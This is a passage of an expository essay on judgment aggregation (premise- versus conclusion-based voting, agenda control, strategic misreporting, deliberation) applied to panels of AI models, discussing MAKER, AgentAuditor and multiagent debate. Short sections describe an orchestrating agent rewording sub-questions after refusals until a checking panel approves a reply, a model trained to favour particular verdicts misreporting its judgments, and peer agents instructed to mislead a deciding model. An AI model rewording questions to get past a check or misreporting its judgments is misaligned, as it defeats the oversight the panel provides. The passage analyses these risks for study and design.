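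Which procedure is right more often overall depends on what share of candidates deserve the post. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the conclusion-based vote is right in 77 per cent of cases and the premise-based vote in 76 per cent. Both are only slightly better than rejecting every candidate, which would be right 75 per cent of the time. The premise-based vote is right more often than the conclusion-based vote when each premise is true more than about 57 per cent of the time.

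In larger groups the difference on true conclusions becomes enormous:

| Members, each right 65% of the time | Premise-based vote accepts a true conclusion | Conclusion-based vote accepts a true conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 38% |
| 11 | 72% | 30% |
| 101 | over 99% | 6% |

Adding members makes the premise-based vote more accurate because each member is more likely than not to be right about each premise. When the conclusion is true, it makes the conclusion-based vote less accurate, because each member has only a 42 per cent chance of accepting that conclusion. In large groups, the conclusion-based vote rejects true conclusions whenever members' accuracy is below about 71 per cent. List found the same threshold for contradictory majorities, because the two procedures disagree exactly when majority verdicts on all the propositions would conflict.

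If members are right more often than not, large groups reject a false conclusion under either procedure, but the conclusion-based vote needs fewer members to become reliable. Accordingly, Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the conclusion-based vote does best in small groups of weak judges where few candidates deserve to pass, and that the premise-based vote is better in most other conditions.

List shows that these results reverse when either premise is enough for the conclusion. Suppose a panel blocks a chatbot's reply if it breaks either of two policies, and its three members are again right about each policy 65 per cent of the time. The panel has a 62 per cent chance of blocking a harmless reply if members vote on whether to block it, and a 48 per cent chance if they vote on each policy, so the conclusion-based vote now produces a wrong yes more often.

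### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the correct conclusion through two mistakes. If the lecturer teaches well but does poor research, the department may find that the research is excellent and the teaching is not. It correctly refuses the lecturer the post, but gives a false explanation and useless advice.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure meets this standard when a majority is right about each premise, and the conclusion-based procedure meets it when the same majority is right about all of them. The second condition implies the first, so the premise-based procedure always does at least as well on this measure.

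If three members each judge a premise correctly 65 per cent of the time, the premise-based vote reaches the correct answer for the right reasons 52 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based vote 38 per cent, whichever premises are true. When exactly one premise is true, the conclusion-based vote gives the correct answer 87 per cent of the time, but in more than half of those cases at most one member has judged both premises correctly.

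Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour the premise-based procedure for groups that want to get both the decision and its reasons right. A group that cares only about the decision may prefer the conclusion-based procedure. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention the reliabilist view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method. On that view, the conclusion-based vote is the better way to produce knowledge wherever it is the more reliable method.

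Whether an AI committee should vote on the reasons or on the conclusion depends on how the reasons will be used. A program that only releases or blocks a chatbot's reply can ignore them. But if the program also uses them to guide the chatbot's revision, a correct refusal for the wrong reason will lead the chatbot to fix the wrong thing.

### Giving the conclusion some weight

A group can also count the votes on both the premises and the conclusion. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) generalizes the distance-based rule of the previous section by giving disagreement about the conclusion a weight *t*. A weight of 0 gives the premise-based procedure, 1 gives the usual distance-based rule, and an infinitely large weight gives the conclusion-based procedure.

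The group accepts the conclusion if, for every premise,

(margin on the premise) + *t* × (margin on the conclusion) > 0,

where a margin is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. For the hundred readings of the contract, the margin is 30 on each premise and −20 on liability. The defendant is therefore liable for any weight below 1.5.

The formula also shows how accurate members must be for a large group to accept a true conclusion. If each member is right about each of two premises with probability *p*, the average margin per member is 2*p* − 1 on a premise and 2*p*² − 1 on the conclusion. With a weight of 0 on the conclusion, *p* must be above 0.5. With a weight of 1, *p*² + *p* must be above 1, so *p* must be above about 0.62. If only the conclusion counts, *p*² must be above 0.5, so *p* must be above about 0.71.

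Hartmann and colleagues present these thresholds as holding for any number of premises, but in their proof each member accepts the conclusion with probability *p*², which is correct only for two premises. With three premises, the thresholds for the distance-based and conclusion-based rules rise to about 0.68 and 0.79. The threshold for the premise-based rule stays at 0.5, so the correction strengthens their case for that rule.

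They recommend giving the conclusion a low weight unless the group is small and its members are barely better than chance. In such groups, a majority for a premise can easily arise by luck. The advice still held in a test where wrongly accepting the conclusion was penalised more heavily than wrongly rejecting it, with 11 members who were right 70 per cent of the time. Correlation between the premises made only a modest difference, although with less accurate members it was a reason to give the conclusion some weight.

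Hartmann and colleagues also compared these rules with an ideal outside decision-maker who knows how accurate the members are and how likely each premise is to be true, and who combines this with their votes using Bayes' theorem. With 11 members, and premises that were each 70 per cent likely to be true, the premise-based vote came very close to this ideal. A decision-maker who had to guess the members' accuracy did better to overestimate it, which means following the majority on each premise, than to underestimate it, which means ignoring good evidence.

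### A million votes in a row

A pipeline that splits a task into parts, votes on each part and computes the result from the winners uses something like the premise-based procedure. The most extreme example is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

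In MAKER, each agent handles a single move. It receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same question independently, and the program collects answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. The program then passes the winning position to the agents responsible for the next move.

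If each agent is right with probability *p* and all the wrong agents give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

Without voting, an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, but raises that chance to only about 35 per cent. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 per cent.

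Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and required a lead of three votes, and MAKER solved the puzzle without error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Giving each agent several steps at once would raise the cost exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because two agents' answers match only if they match on every step.

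A conclusion-based vote would be hopeless here because each member would have to submit a complete solution. For most members to be right, each would have to make, on average, fewer than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves. The accuracy required on each premise rises from 71 per cent for two premises to more than 99.9999 per cent for a million.

The method also depends on members making different mistakes. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. In the full experiment, however, Meyerson and colleagues found more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers often come from faulty reasoning. Even with this filter, one step took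 18 rounds of voting.

If the model is usually wrong on a particular step, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. When 40 per cent of agents give the right answer and the rest agree on a wrong one, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer wins, every later agent starts from the wrong position, even if its own reasoning is perfect.

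*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents (2026)* treats MAKER as evidence for its theory that breaking up a task keeps errors small enough for checks to remove. But it acknowledges that the resemblance is only structural, because the theory assumes checks that establish an answer with certainty, whereas MAKER relies on repeated samples that are probably right.

The experiment shows that step-by-step voting can make execution extremely reliable, but the Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. Every agent received a correct strategy, every step had the same form, and Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answer to each step, so they could measure the model's accuracy before choosing how large a lead to require. A developer who splits up a legal review has none of these advantages. The experiment also did not include a vote on the strategy, which corresponds to the legal rule in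 the court case.

The court's judges also have opinions on every premise and on the conclusion, while most of MAKER's agents are given only one step. These agents have no opinion on whether the whole solution is right, so their votes cannot contradict it. MAKER avoids one possible inconsistency by counting an agent's move and the resulting position as a single answer. If it counted them separately, the winning move might not lead to the winning position.

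Even in a pipeline without such votes, a correct final result doesn't show that every step was correct. *MASIF (2026)* classifies errors that arise inside multi-agent systems and what happens to them. In 20 per cent of the cases, the agent that made the error corrected it almost immediately, and in another 14 per cent it worked around the problem. Other errors needed a different agent to repair them. The classification doesn't establish what caused a run to succeed, but it suggests that checking only final answers will miss many faults.

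### Judging by a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. When a panel of models applies one, the developer faces the same choice as the university department. The models can vote on each criterion, or each model can apply the whole rubric and vote on whether the work passes.

Suppose an answer must meet all five criteria to pass, and each of three judges is right about each criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently. A good answer passes 87 per cent of the time if the panel votes on each criterion, but only 63 per cent of the time if it votes on the answer as a whole. An answer that fails exactly one criterion wrongly passes 2.5 per cent of the time with separate votes and 1.2 per cent with a vote on the whole answer. Separate votes are clearly better here unless bad answers are very common or passing one does serious harm.

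The choice makes no difference if the judges give numerical scores and the program only adds and averages them, because the average of the judges' totals equals the total of their averages for each criterion. The choice can affect the result if the program turns each criterion into a pass or fail before combining them, or if work must reach a minimum score on every criterion.

Separate votes also make it easier to notice when judges depart from the rubric, though they don't prevent it. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise the possibility that members of the department ignore teaching or bring in private concerns, which a single yes-or-no vote would hide. A model could likewise ignore a criterion or reward something the rubric doesn't mention. However, separate votes also let a judge block the conclusion by voting against a premise it believes.

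### Comparing reasons where they diverge

Language models usually write out their reasons, so a program can look for the point where they disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAuditor that does this. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and arranges the steps in a tree. Steps with similar meanings share a branch, and a new branch begins wherever an agent's reasoning differs from the others'.

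At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared reasoning before it and the next few steps on each branch. It then chooses a branch based on five criteria: factual accuracy, logic, the constraints of the problem, the assumptions made and how concise the reasoning is. The auditor returns only its overall choice, so its judgments on the five criteria are not counted separately. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches so that it would not simply follow the more popular one.

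They compared several ways of combining the agents' answers to school-level maths problems from GSM8K:

| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the complete answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The first row is true by definition. AgentAuditor chose the correct answer in about two-thirds of the cases where only a minority of agents had it, and it rarely overturned a correct majority. Across four kinds of multi-agent system and four benchmarks, it beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. It also used 45 per cent fewer tokens than a model that judged the complete answers, because it read only the parts in dispute.

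All the models were small, and AgentAuditor's advantage shrank with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model but at most 0.7 points with the strongest. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, AgentAuditor cannot help if every agent makes the same mistake, and it adds little when a majority vote is already nearly always right.

Every complete path through AgentAuditor's tree comes from at least one agent, so the group ends up with reasons that some agent put forward together, unless the program has merged steps that only look alike. The premise-based procedure can accept a combination of premises that no member accepts. This makes it riskier but also more powerful, because it can combine a correct first step from one member with a correct second step from another. If the later steps of a path are wrong, AgentAuditor can't replace them with steps from a different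 branch.

### Who divides the question

In a court, the law determines which questions are the premises, but in an AI pipeline a developer or a planning agent has to choose them, and the choice can change the verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the premise-based procedure can give different results depending on how far back in the argument the group votes.

Suppose the defendant had an obligation if either clause 4 or clause 9 of the contract imposed one. One model finds an obligation only in clause 4, another only in clause 9, and the third finds none. A pipeline that votes on each clause separately rejects both and concludes that there was no obligation. A pipeline that votes on whether there was any obligation concludes, by two to one, that there was. Both use the premise-based procedure with the same three opinions, so whoever splits a question into parts has some control over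 the verdict.

A committee could vote on how to divide a task. Meyerson and colleagues sketch a version of MAKER in which some agents propose ways to split a task in two and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Such a vote resembles the "metavote" that Kornhauser and Sager recommended to courts, but multiplication is a much easier test than law because anyone can check whether the parts combine into the right product.

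Voting on each premise separately may not improve accuracy, even when the premises are logically independent. List notes that if a member who is right about one premise is always right about the other, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion always give the same result. This could happen when a model misreads a document at the start and carries the misreading into every answer.

A member may also reject the way the question is divided into premises. Suppose all three judges agree that the defendant had an obligation and broke it, but two of them think liability also requires that the claimant lost money, and the claimant lost none. The premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable because the votes on both premises are unanimous, even though two of the three judges reject that conclusion. Those two judges are consistent, because they don't accept the rule that connects the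 premises to the conclusion.

The court can make the rule a third premise, which states that in this case the defendant is liable if and only if the other two premises hold. It then accepts the obligation and the action, rejects the rule, and finds the defendant not liable. A pipeline whose agents may only answer yes or no to each part cannot record such an objection, and a filter like MAKER's might even discard an agent for giving a long explanation of why the question is badly put. That filter makes sense in a puzzle with a known strategy, where a long answer usually indicates confusion. In a legal review, it could remove the only member whose answer identifies a missing premise. A developer can avoid this by letting agents reject the way the question is divided and passing the case to a person if enough of them do, but the committee then no longer reaches a verdict on every profile.

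## Agenda control and strategic members

The premise-based procedure is one case of the sequential priority rule, under which a group's earlier verdicts bind its later ones, even when most members disagree.

The same three judges can produce three different results, depending on the order of the questions:

| Order of questions | First verdict | Second verdict | Third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation, action, liability | *p* (by vote) | *q* (by vote) | *r* (follows) |
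| Obligation, liability, action | *p* (by vote) | not-*r* (by vote) | not-*q* (follows) |
| Action, liability, obligation | *q* (by vote) | not-*r* (by vote) | not-*p* (follows) |

If the court decides liability last, it finds the defendant liable. If it decides the action last, it finds that the defendant had an obligation and kept it. If it decides the obligation last, it finds that the defendant did the action but was free to do it. Swapping the first two questions changes nothing, so these results cover all six possible orders. Each result matches exactly one judge's opinion, so whoever sets the order in effect chooses which judge's opinion the court adopts.

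List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proves that the order in which a group considers propositions can change its verdict on some proposition if and only if the verdicts it would reach on each proposition separately are inconsistent. With three judges voting by majority, order therefore makes no difference in 58 of the 64 possible profiles. Order matters much more in large groups of moderately accurate members, whose majority verdicts almost always conflict when both premises are true.

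The order in which a group considers issues can even lead it to a decision that every member opposes. List imagines a government of three that considers raising spending on education, health care and defence. Each member wants to raise a different pair of these budgets. All three oppose a tax rise, and all agree that raising all three budgets would require one. If the government considers taxes first and defence last, it rejects the tax rise, spends more on education and health care, and must then refuse defence. If it considers taxes last, it has already raised all three budgets and must raise taxes, which nobody wants. A minister who cares about defence could therefore ask to discuss taxes last, or could avoid the tax rise by putting taxes and defence first and health care last.

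Some orders have a good justification. Precedent may bind a court, and a government that breaks an early commitment may lose credibility. It also seems reasonable to settle constitutional questions before questions of ordinary law. Whoever sets the order should be able to justify it in this way without mentioning the result.

Higher thresholds remove only part of the agenda setter's power. If the court accepts only propositions with more than two-thirds of the votes, changing the order in which it considers them cannot reverse its verdict, but can still determine whether it reaches one. In the earlier example of ten judges, seven accept each premise and four accept liability. If the court takes the premises first, liability follows from them. If it takes liability first, neither side has enough votes, and the court moves on without a verdict.

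A single person can be equally sensitive to order. In another of List's examples, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to decide what to do after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. They are also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that it is justifiable if it does. They reach opposite conclusions about national service depending on whether they consider freedom or crime first, although every step is valid. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses this model to explain framing effects, in which presenting the same problem differently changes an agent's choice.

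Something similar could happen when a language model answers linked questions in one chat. Filbry and colleagues found that models' probabilities were more coherent in that setting. If this coherence comes from models fitting later answers to earlier ones, the order of the questions may determine which answers they give.

### Changing the questions

An agenda setter can also change which propositions the group votes on. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although most members disagree.

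| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | yes | no | no | no |
| The economy will grow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If the economy grows, prices will rise | yes | yes | no | yes |

The chair takes the question about prices off the agenda and replaces it with the other two propositions. Both pass, and together they imply that prices will rise. The board never votes on all three, so its official verdicts contain no contradiction to alert anyone.

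Dietrich identifies two requirements as central to preventing agenda manipulation. The first is independence, which means that the verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. Otherwise, an agenda setter may be able to reverse a verdict by adding or removing other propositions that affect it. The second is that the group must respect every consensus among its members, including a consensus on something they never vote on directly.

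The court's veto rule accepts a proposition if all the judges do and rejects it otherwise. This rule is independent but does not respect every consensus. All three judges believe that at least one premise is true, yet the court rejects both premises. An agenda setter could exploit this by asking the judges directly whether at least one premise is true, since they would all say yes.

Dietrich proves that any rule that meets both requirements and always gives consistent and complete verdicts must be a dictatorship. The only exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and agendas in which each question is a stricter version of the one before, such as whether a project will cost more than £1 million, £2 million or £3 million. The theorem applies even to three logically unconnected questions.

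But the consensus requirement is very strong. Dietrich shows that it is equivalent to requiring the group's judgment set to match some member's in each case. A committee could then never combine one member's correct finding about the contract with another's correct finding about the action, and the ability to do this is one of the main attractions of voting on the premises.

### Members who misreport their judgments

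Members can also influence the result by reporting judgments they don't hold. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if, in at least one profile, a member who disagrees with the group's verdict on some proposition could change that verdict by submitting a different judgment set. They prove that a rule with a universal domain is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

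One half of the proof is short. Under an independent rule, a member can affect the verdict on *p* only by changing their answer on *p*. If the rule is also monotonic, reversing their honest answer cannot bring the verdict closer to what they believe.

For the other half, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same members accept *p* but the group reaches different verdicts on it. Turn one profile into the other by replacing the members' judgment sets one at a time. At some step the group's verdict on *p* changes, even though the member whose set was replaced has the same opinion of *p* in both sets. Let A be the set that makes the group agree with this member about *p*, and let B be the other. A member who honestly holds B can then gain by submitting A. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, extra support can cause the group to reject a proposition,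 so a supporter can gain by pretending to oppose it.

Together with the impossibility theorems, this result limits what a group can have. List describes the choice as a trade-off between degenerate rules, such as dictatorships, and manipulable ones. A group can avoid both by leaving some questions open, as these rules for the court show:

| Rule | Always consistent? | Always complete? | Manipulable? |
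|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every proposition | no | yes | no |
| Threshold above two-thirds | yes | no | no |
| Conclusion-based procedure | yes | no | no |
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based procedure | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential priority rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Distance-based rule, with a fixed tie-break | yes | yes | yes |

The veto rule is another solution because it is consistent, complete and non-manipulable, provided the judges don't vote on the legal rule itself.

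### Caring about the reasons or the outcome

Under the premise-based procedure, the court finds the defendant liable. Judge 3 disagrees, believing the defendant did the action but had no obligation to avoid it. If Judge 3 falsely votes that the defendant did not do the action, that premise fails by two votes to one, and the defendant wins.

| Judge 3's vote on the action | Court's judgment set | Premises on which Judge 3 disagrees | Does Judge 3 agree on liability? |
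|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (honest) | *p*, *q*, *r* | 1 | no |
| No (false) | *p*, not-*q*, not-*r* | 2 | yes |

Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on what Judge 3 wants. Dietrich and List call members outcome-oriented if they care only whether the group's conclusion matches their own, and reason-oriented if they care only about the premises. An outcome-oriented Judge 3 should lie, but Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based procedure never gives reason-oriented members an incentive to misreport. If Judge 3 cares equally about all three propositions, the lie gains nothing, because the court disagrees with Judge 3 on two of them either way.

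The false vote also hides the discursive dilemma. The reported majorities for *p*, not-*q* and not-*r* are consistent, so the court's records would show no sign that the judges' real opinions conflict.

Judge 2 could use the same strategy by voting against the obligation. If both judges care only about the outcome, voting against both premises is sometimes better for them than voting honestly and never worse. This holds however their colleagues vote, so a secret ballot would not stop them.

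If all members are outcome-oriented, those who reject the conclusion can vote against every premise, and those who accept it can vote for every premise. Each premise then receives as many votes as the conclusion would have. Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give the same verdict on the conclusion when members vote this way.

The premise-based procedure then loses its advantage in accuracy. In the earlier example of 101 members, strategic voting would cut the chance of accepting a true conclusion from over 99 per cent to 6 per cent. Members need not be selfish to vote this way, because each may sincerely believe their own conclusion is correct. But a member who cared more about the group being right than agreeing with them might hesitate to cancel out their colleagues' evidence.

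Some members don't want the group to share their beliefs. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but would pay higher taxes if the group said so. The owner would have a reason to lie even if the owner's vote alone decided the group's judgment.

### Does computational difficulty help?

Working out how to manipulate a vote can be computationally hard. Endriss and colleagues studied members who want the group's judgment set to be as close as possible to their own in Hamming distance. They proved that deciding whether such a member can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues extended this work to premise-based rules with other thresholds and to members with other kinds of preferences in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment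 Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*.

This hardness is weak protection because it concerns the hardest cases, and a manipulator may face an easy one. The court's agenda has only four consistent judgment sets, so Judge 3 can try them all. An outcome-oriented member who wants to defeat a conclusion that requires every premise can simply vote against every premise, without calculating anything. Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that theoretical hardness provides protection in practice. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* proves that manipulation under several rules belongs to an even harder class of problems, but it also provides algorithms for solving it.

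Not knowing how the other members vote may be a bigger obstacle to manipulation. Endriss and colleagues assume that the manipulator knows everyone's votes, which is rarely true when members answer separately.

### Who sets the agenda in an AI committee

In an AI committee, the agenda setter is the prompt or orchestrating agent that supplies and orders the sub-questions. It can determine the verdict even if it has no preference about the result. Suppose the panel that checks a chatbot's replies is split in the same way as the court. If the agent asks separately whether a reply is accurate and whether it complies with company policy, the reply goes out. If the agent asks only whether the reply may be sent, the panel blocks it. An agent that rewrites its sub-questions after each refusal is riskier, because it may keep rewriting them until the panel approves the reply.

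A developer can reduce this discretion by fixing the questions and their order before any member answers. If every member answers every question, a program can also check whether the order matters. List's theorem means that it only has to check whether the majority verdicts are consistent, rather than try every order. If the verdicts are inconsistent, there is good reason to send the case to a person. Consistent verdicts are less informative if members may have misreported their judgments, as Judge 3's false vote shows.

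Whether AI members have any reason to misreport is a separate question. A model trained only to judge each question accurately has no obvious reason to, but one rewarded in training whenever the panel reached a particular verdict might learn to behave like an outcome-oriented judge.

### What sways a model that reads its peers

When one model reads the other members' answers and then decides, members can influence it by how they argue as well as by what they answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this with a deciding model and five peers, some of which they instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the use of software tools, and each had a known correct answer.

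Most deciding models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini also became much less accurate once misleading peers were in the majority.

These results are less alarming than they sound because the prompt told the deciding model to base its answer on its peers' responses, and all the misleading peers argued for the same answer. A plain majority vote would therefore have been wrong whenever three of the misleading peers followed their instructions.

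The effect of argument length is harder to justify. Ko and colleagues had one misleading peer lengthen its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social bias, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the text contained enough information to answer the question, but almost nothing when the correct answer was that it couldn't be known. The misleading peer gave the same answer at every length, so a rule that counted only the answers would have produced the same result each time.

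More capable peers were also more misleading, perhaps because they wrote better arguments. In one case, a Qwen2.5 7B model chose the answer of a single Qwen2.5 14B peer over the correct answer given by four other peers. Models may also be especially receptive to peers from their own model family. On several tasks, misleading Qwen2.5 14B peers harmed Qwen deciding models more than misleading GPT-4o peers did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

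Style mattered less consistently. When three misleading peers stressed their expertise or presented a structured, logical case, Qwen2.5 14B was less accurate on academic questions than with three neutral ones. Style had little effect on the smaller Qwen model, which occasionally did slightly better.

The models in these experiments are well behind the best current ones, and the misleading peers were following instructions, so the figures don't show how often ordinary peers would mislead a current model. They do suggest that a member can gain influence by writing more in support of its judgments without changing them, which Dietrich and List's definition of manipulability doesn't cover. A developer could limit the length of each argument or show the deciding model only the judgments. Without the arguments, though, the deciding model couldn't notice that a minority had found a mistake in the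 majority's reasoning.

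## Deliberation before the vote

The aggregation rules in the previous sections take members' judgments as given. If members talk before voting, some may change their judgments, and the profiles that cause contradictions may become rarer. The three judges' majority verdicts conflict in only six of their 64 possible profiles, so discussion can make the verdicts consistent without making the judges agree.

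### Judges in a line

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes a kind of profile on which majority voting is always consistent. A profile has unidimensional alignment if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The line must be the same for every proposition. List's example has five judges who vote on the legal rule as well as on the other three questions:

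| | Action | Obligation | Liability | Legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge C | no | no | no | yes |
| Judge D | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge E | yes | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

In each column, the answer changes only once from top to bottom. The judges who give the majority's answer therefore form an unbroken block of at least three that starts at one end of the line, and any such block includes Judge C. This means the majority agrees with Judge C on every question, and since Judge C's answers are consistent, the majority's are too. They are consistent even though nobody else shares all of Judge C's opinions and Judges A and E disagree about everything. In a group with an even number of members, the majority accepts whatever the two middle members both accept. Where those two disagree, the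 vote is tied.

The three judges in the standard case cannot form such a line. Only Judge 1 accepts liability, only Judge 2 rejects the action, and only Judge 3 rejects the obligation. Whichever judge stands in the middle therefore disagrees with both neighbours on one question.

If the legal rule is fixed, a court of any size has unidimensional alignment exactly when at least one of those three opinions is missing. A court of three therefore reaches alignment if one judge moves to a different consistent view, but the verdict depends on which judge moves. The court finds the defendant liable if Judge 2 comes to believe that the defendant did the action, but not if Judge 1 comes to doubt the obligation.

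Alignment guarantees consistent majority verdicts but is not necessary for them. If three of five judges accept both premises and the other two each reject a different one, the majority verdicts are consistent even though all three opinions are present.

### Preferences with a single peak

List modelled this condition on one that Duncan Black had proposed for rankings in 1948, which puts the options in a line instead of the members. Rankings meet Black's condition, and are called single-peaked, if each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is between the two on both counts. Some residents will rank coal first and wind last, others will do the reverse, and others will put gas first. If nobody ranks gas last,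 the rankings are single-peaked, and the middle resident's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. In Condorcet's cycle, every option is somebody's last choice, so no option can go in the middle.

Several political theorists, including John Dryzek and Christian List in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), have suggested that discussion makes rankings more single-peaked. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains how this might happen. The residents first notice that they are trading cost against pollution. They then place the three fuels in the same order on that scale, and each ranks the fuels by their distance from a personal favourite. The residents then have what List and colleagues call meta-agreement, which means they agree on what the choice is about, though not on what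 to choose.

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls. In these events, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and question sessions with experts, and then interview them again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line of options. With three options and no ties, this share is never below two-thirds, so it has limited room to rise.

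The share increased after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who had learned more by the end. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase, so the change was not just a side effect of people coming to agree. This is good evidence that disagreement can become more orderly without shrinking, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing papers and experts. The participants also ranked policies rather than judging premises and a conclusion.

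Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used computer simulations to study group deliberation in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*. Deliberation usually moved groups towards rankings with a single peak or a single plateau of equally good options, but it tended to create irrational group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### Discussing one question at a time

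List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, asks what a discussion must be like if it is to change anyone's mind. He models it as a function that takes the members' judgment sets before the discussion and returns their judgment sets afterwards. He then considers five conditions:

1. The discussion can start from any profile of consistent and complete judgment sets.
2. Every member ends with a consistent and complete judgment set.
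3. If all members already agree on everything, nothing changes.
4. Each member's initial judgments make a difference to that member's final judgments in at least one case.
5. Each member's final judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' initial judgments on that proposition.

If the agenda is totally blocked and even-number-negatable, only one function meets all five conditions, and under that function nobody ever changes their mind.

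The proof reuses the earlier impossibility theorem. The function that maps everyone's initial judgments to one member's final judgments is formally an aggregation rule. Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 make that rule a dictatorship, so the member always adopts the initial judgments of one particular person. If that person were somebody else, the member's own initial judgments would never matter, and condition 4 would fail. Every member must therefore keep their own initial judgments.

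When people revise each judgment separately during discussion, they can all end up holding the same contradictory views. Suppose each judge in the standard court example looks at the vote on each question and adopts the majority's answer. All three now believe that the defendant had an obligation, broke it and is not liable.

List concludes that a useful discussion usually has to deal with connected questions together, which means giving up condition 5, but members may then gain by misreporting their opinions. His theorem assumes that the outcome depends only on the members' initial judgments, so it does not cover discussions in which the arguments or evidence that members present also affect the outcome. A program comes close to meeting condition 5 if it runs a separate debate on each connected question and shows the models only one another's yes-or-no answers. A developer can avoid this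 by putting all the questions into one debate and asking each model for a complete set of answers at the end.

### Accuracy, agreement and order

A debate can make members more accurate, increase their agreement, or make their remaining disagreement more orderly. Only the last two directly affect whether the group's majority verdicts are consistent. Those verdicts cannot conflict if the members are individually consistent and either all agree or can be lined up, as List describes, so that on each proposition everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it.

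Greater accuracy can make contradictions more likely. When both premises are true and three members judge them independently, raising each member's accuracy on each premise from 50 to 65 per cent increases the risk of contradictory majority verdicts from 9.4 to 13.1 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy the risk falls to 3.9 per cent, because members who are nearly always right nearly always agree.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

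Most experiments on debate between language models measure only accuracy. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual format, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of a ChatGPT model debating for two rounds got 82 per cent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67 per cent for a single copy and 69 per cent for a majority vote. On school-level maths the figures were 85, 77 and 81 per cent, and the gap between debate and voting was within the margin of error. In some cases the debate reached the right answer even though every copy was wrong at first, which a vote on those first answers could not have done.

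The copies almost always ended up agreeing. Du and colleagues called them "agreeable" and found that prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Later work was less favourable to debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared several debate formats with a simple vote among five agents on seven benchmarks. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B when every agent could read all the others' answers:

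| Benchmark | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | Five rounds of debate, then a vote |
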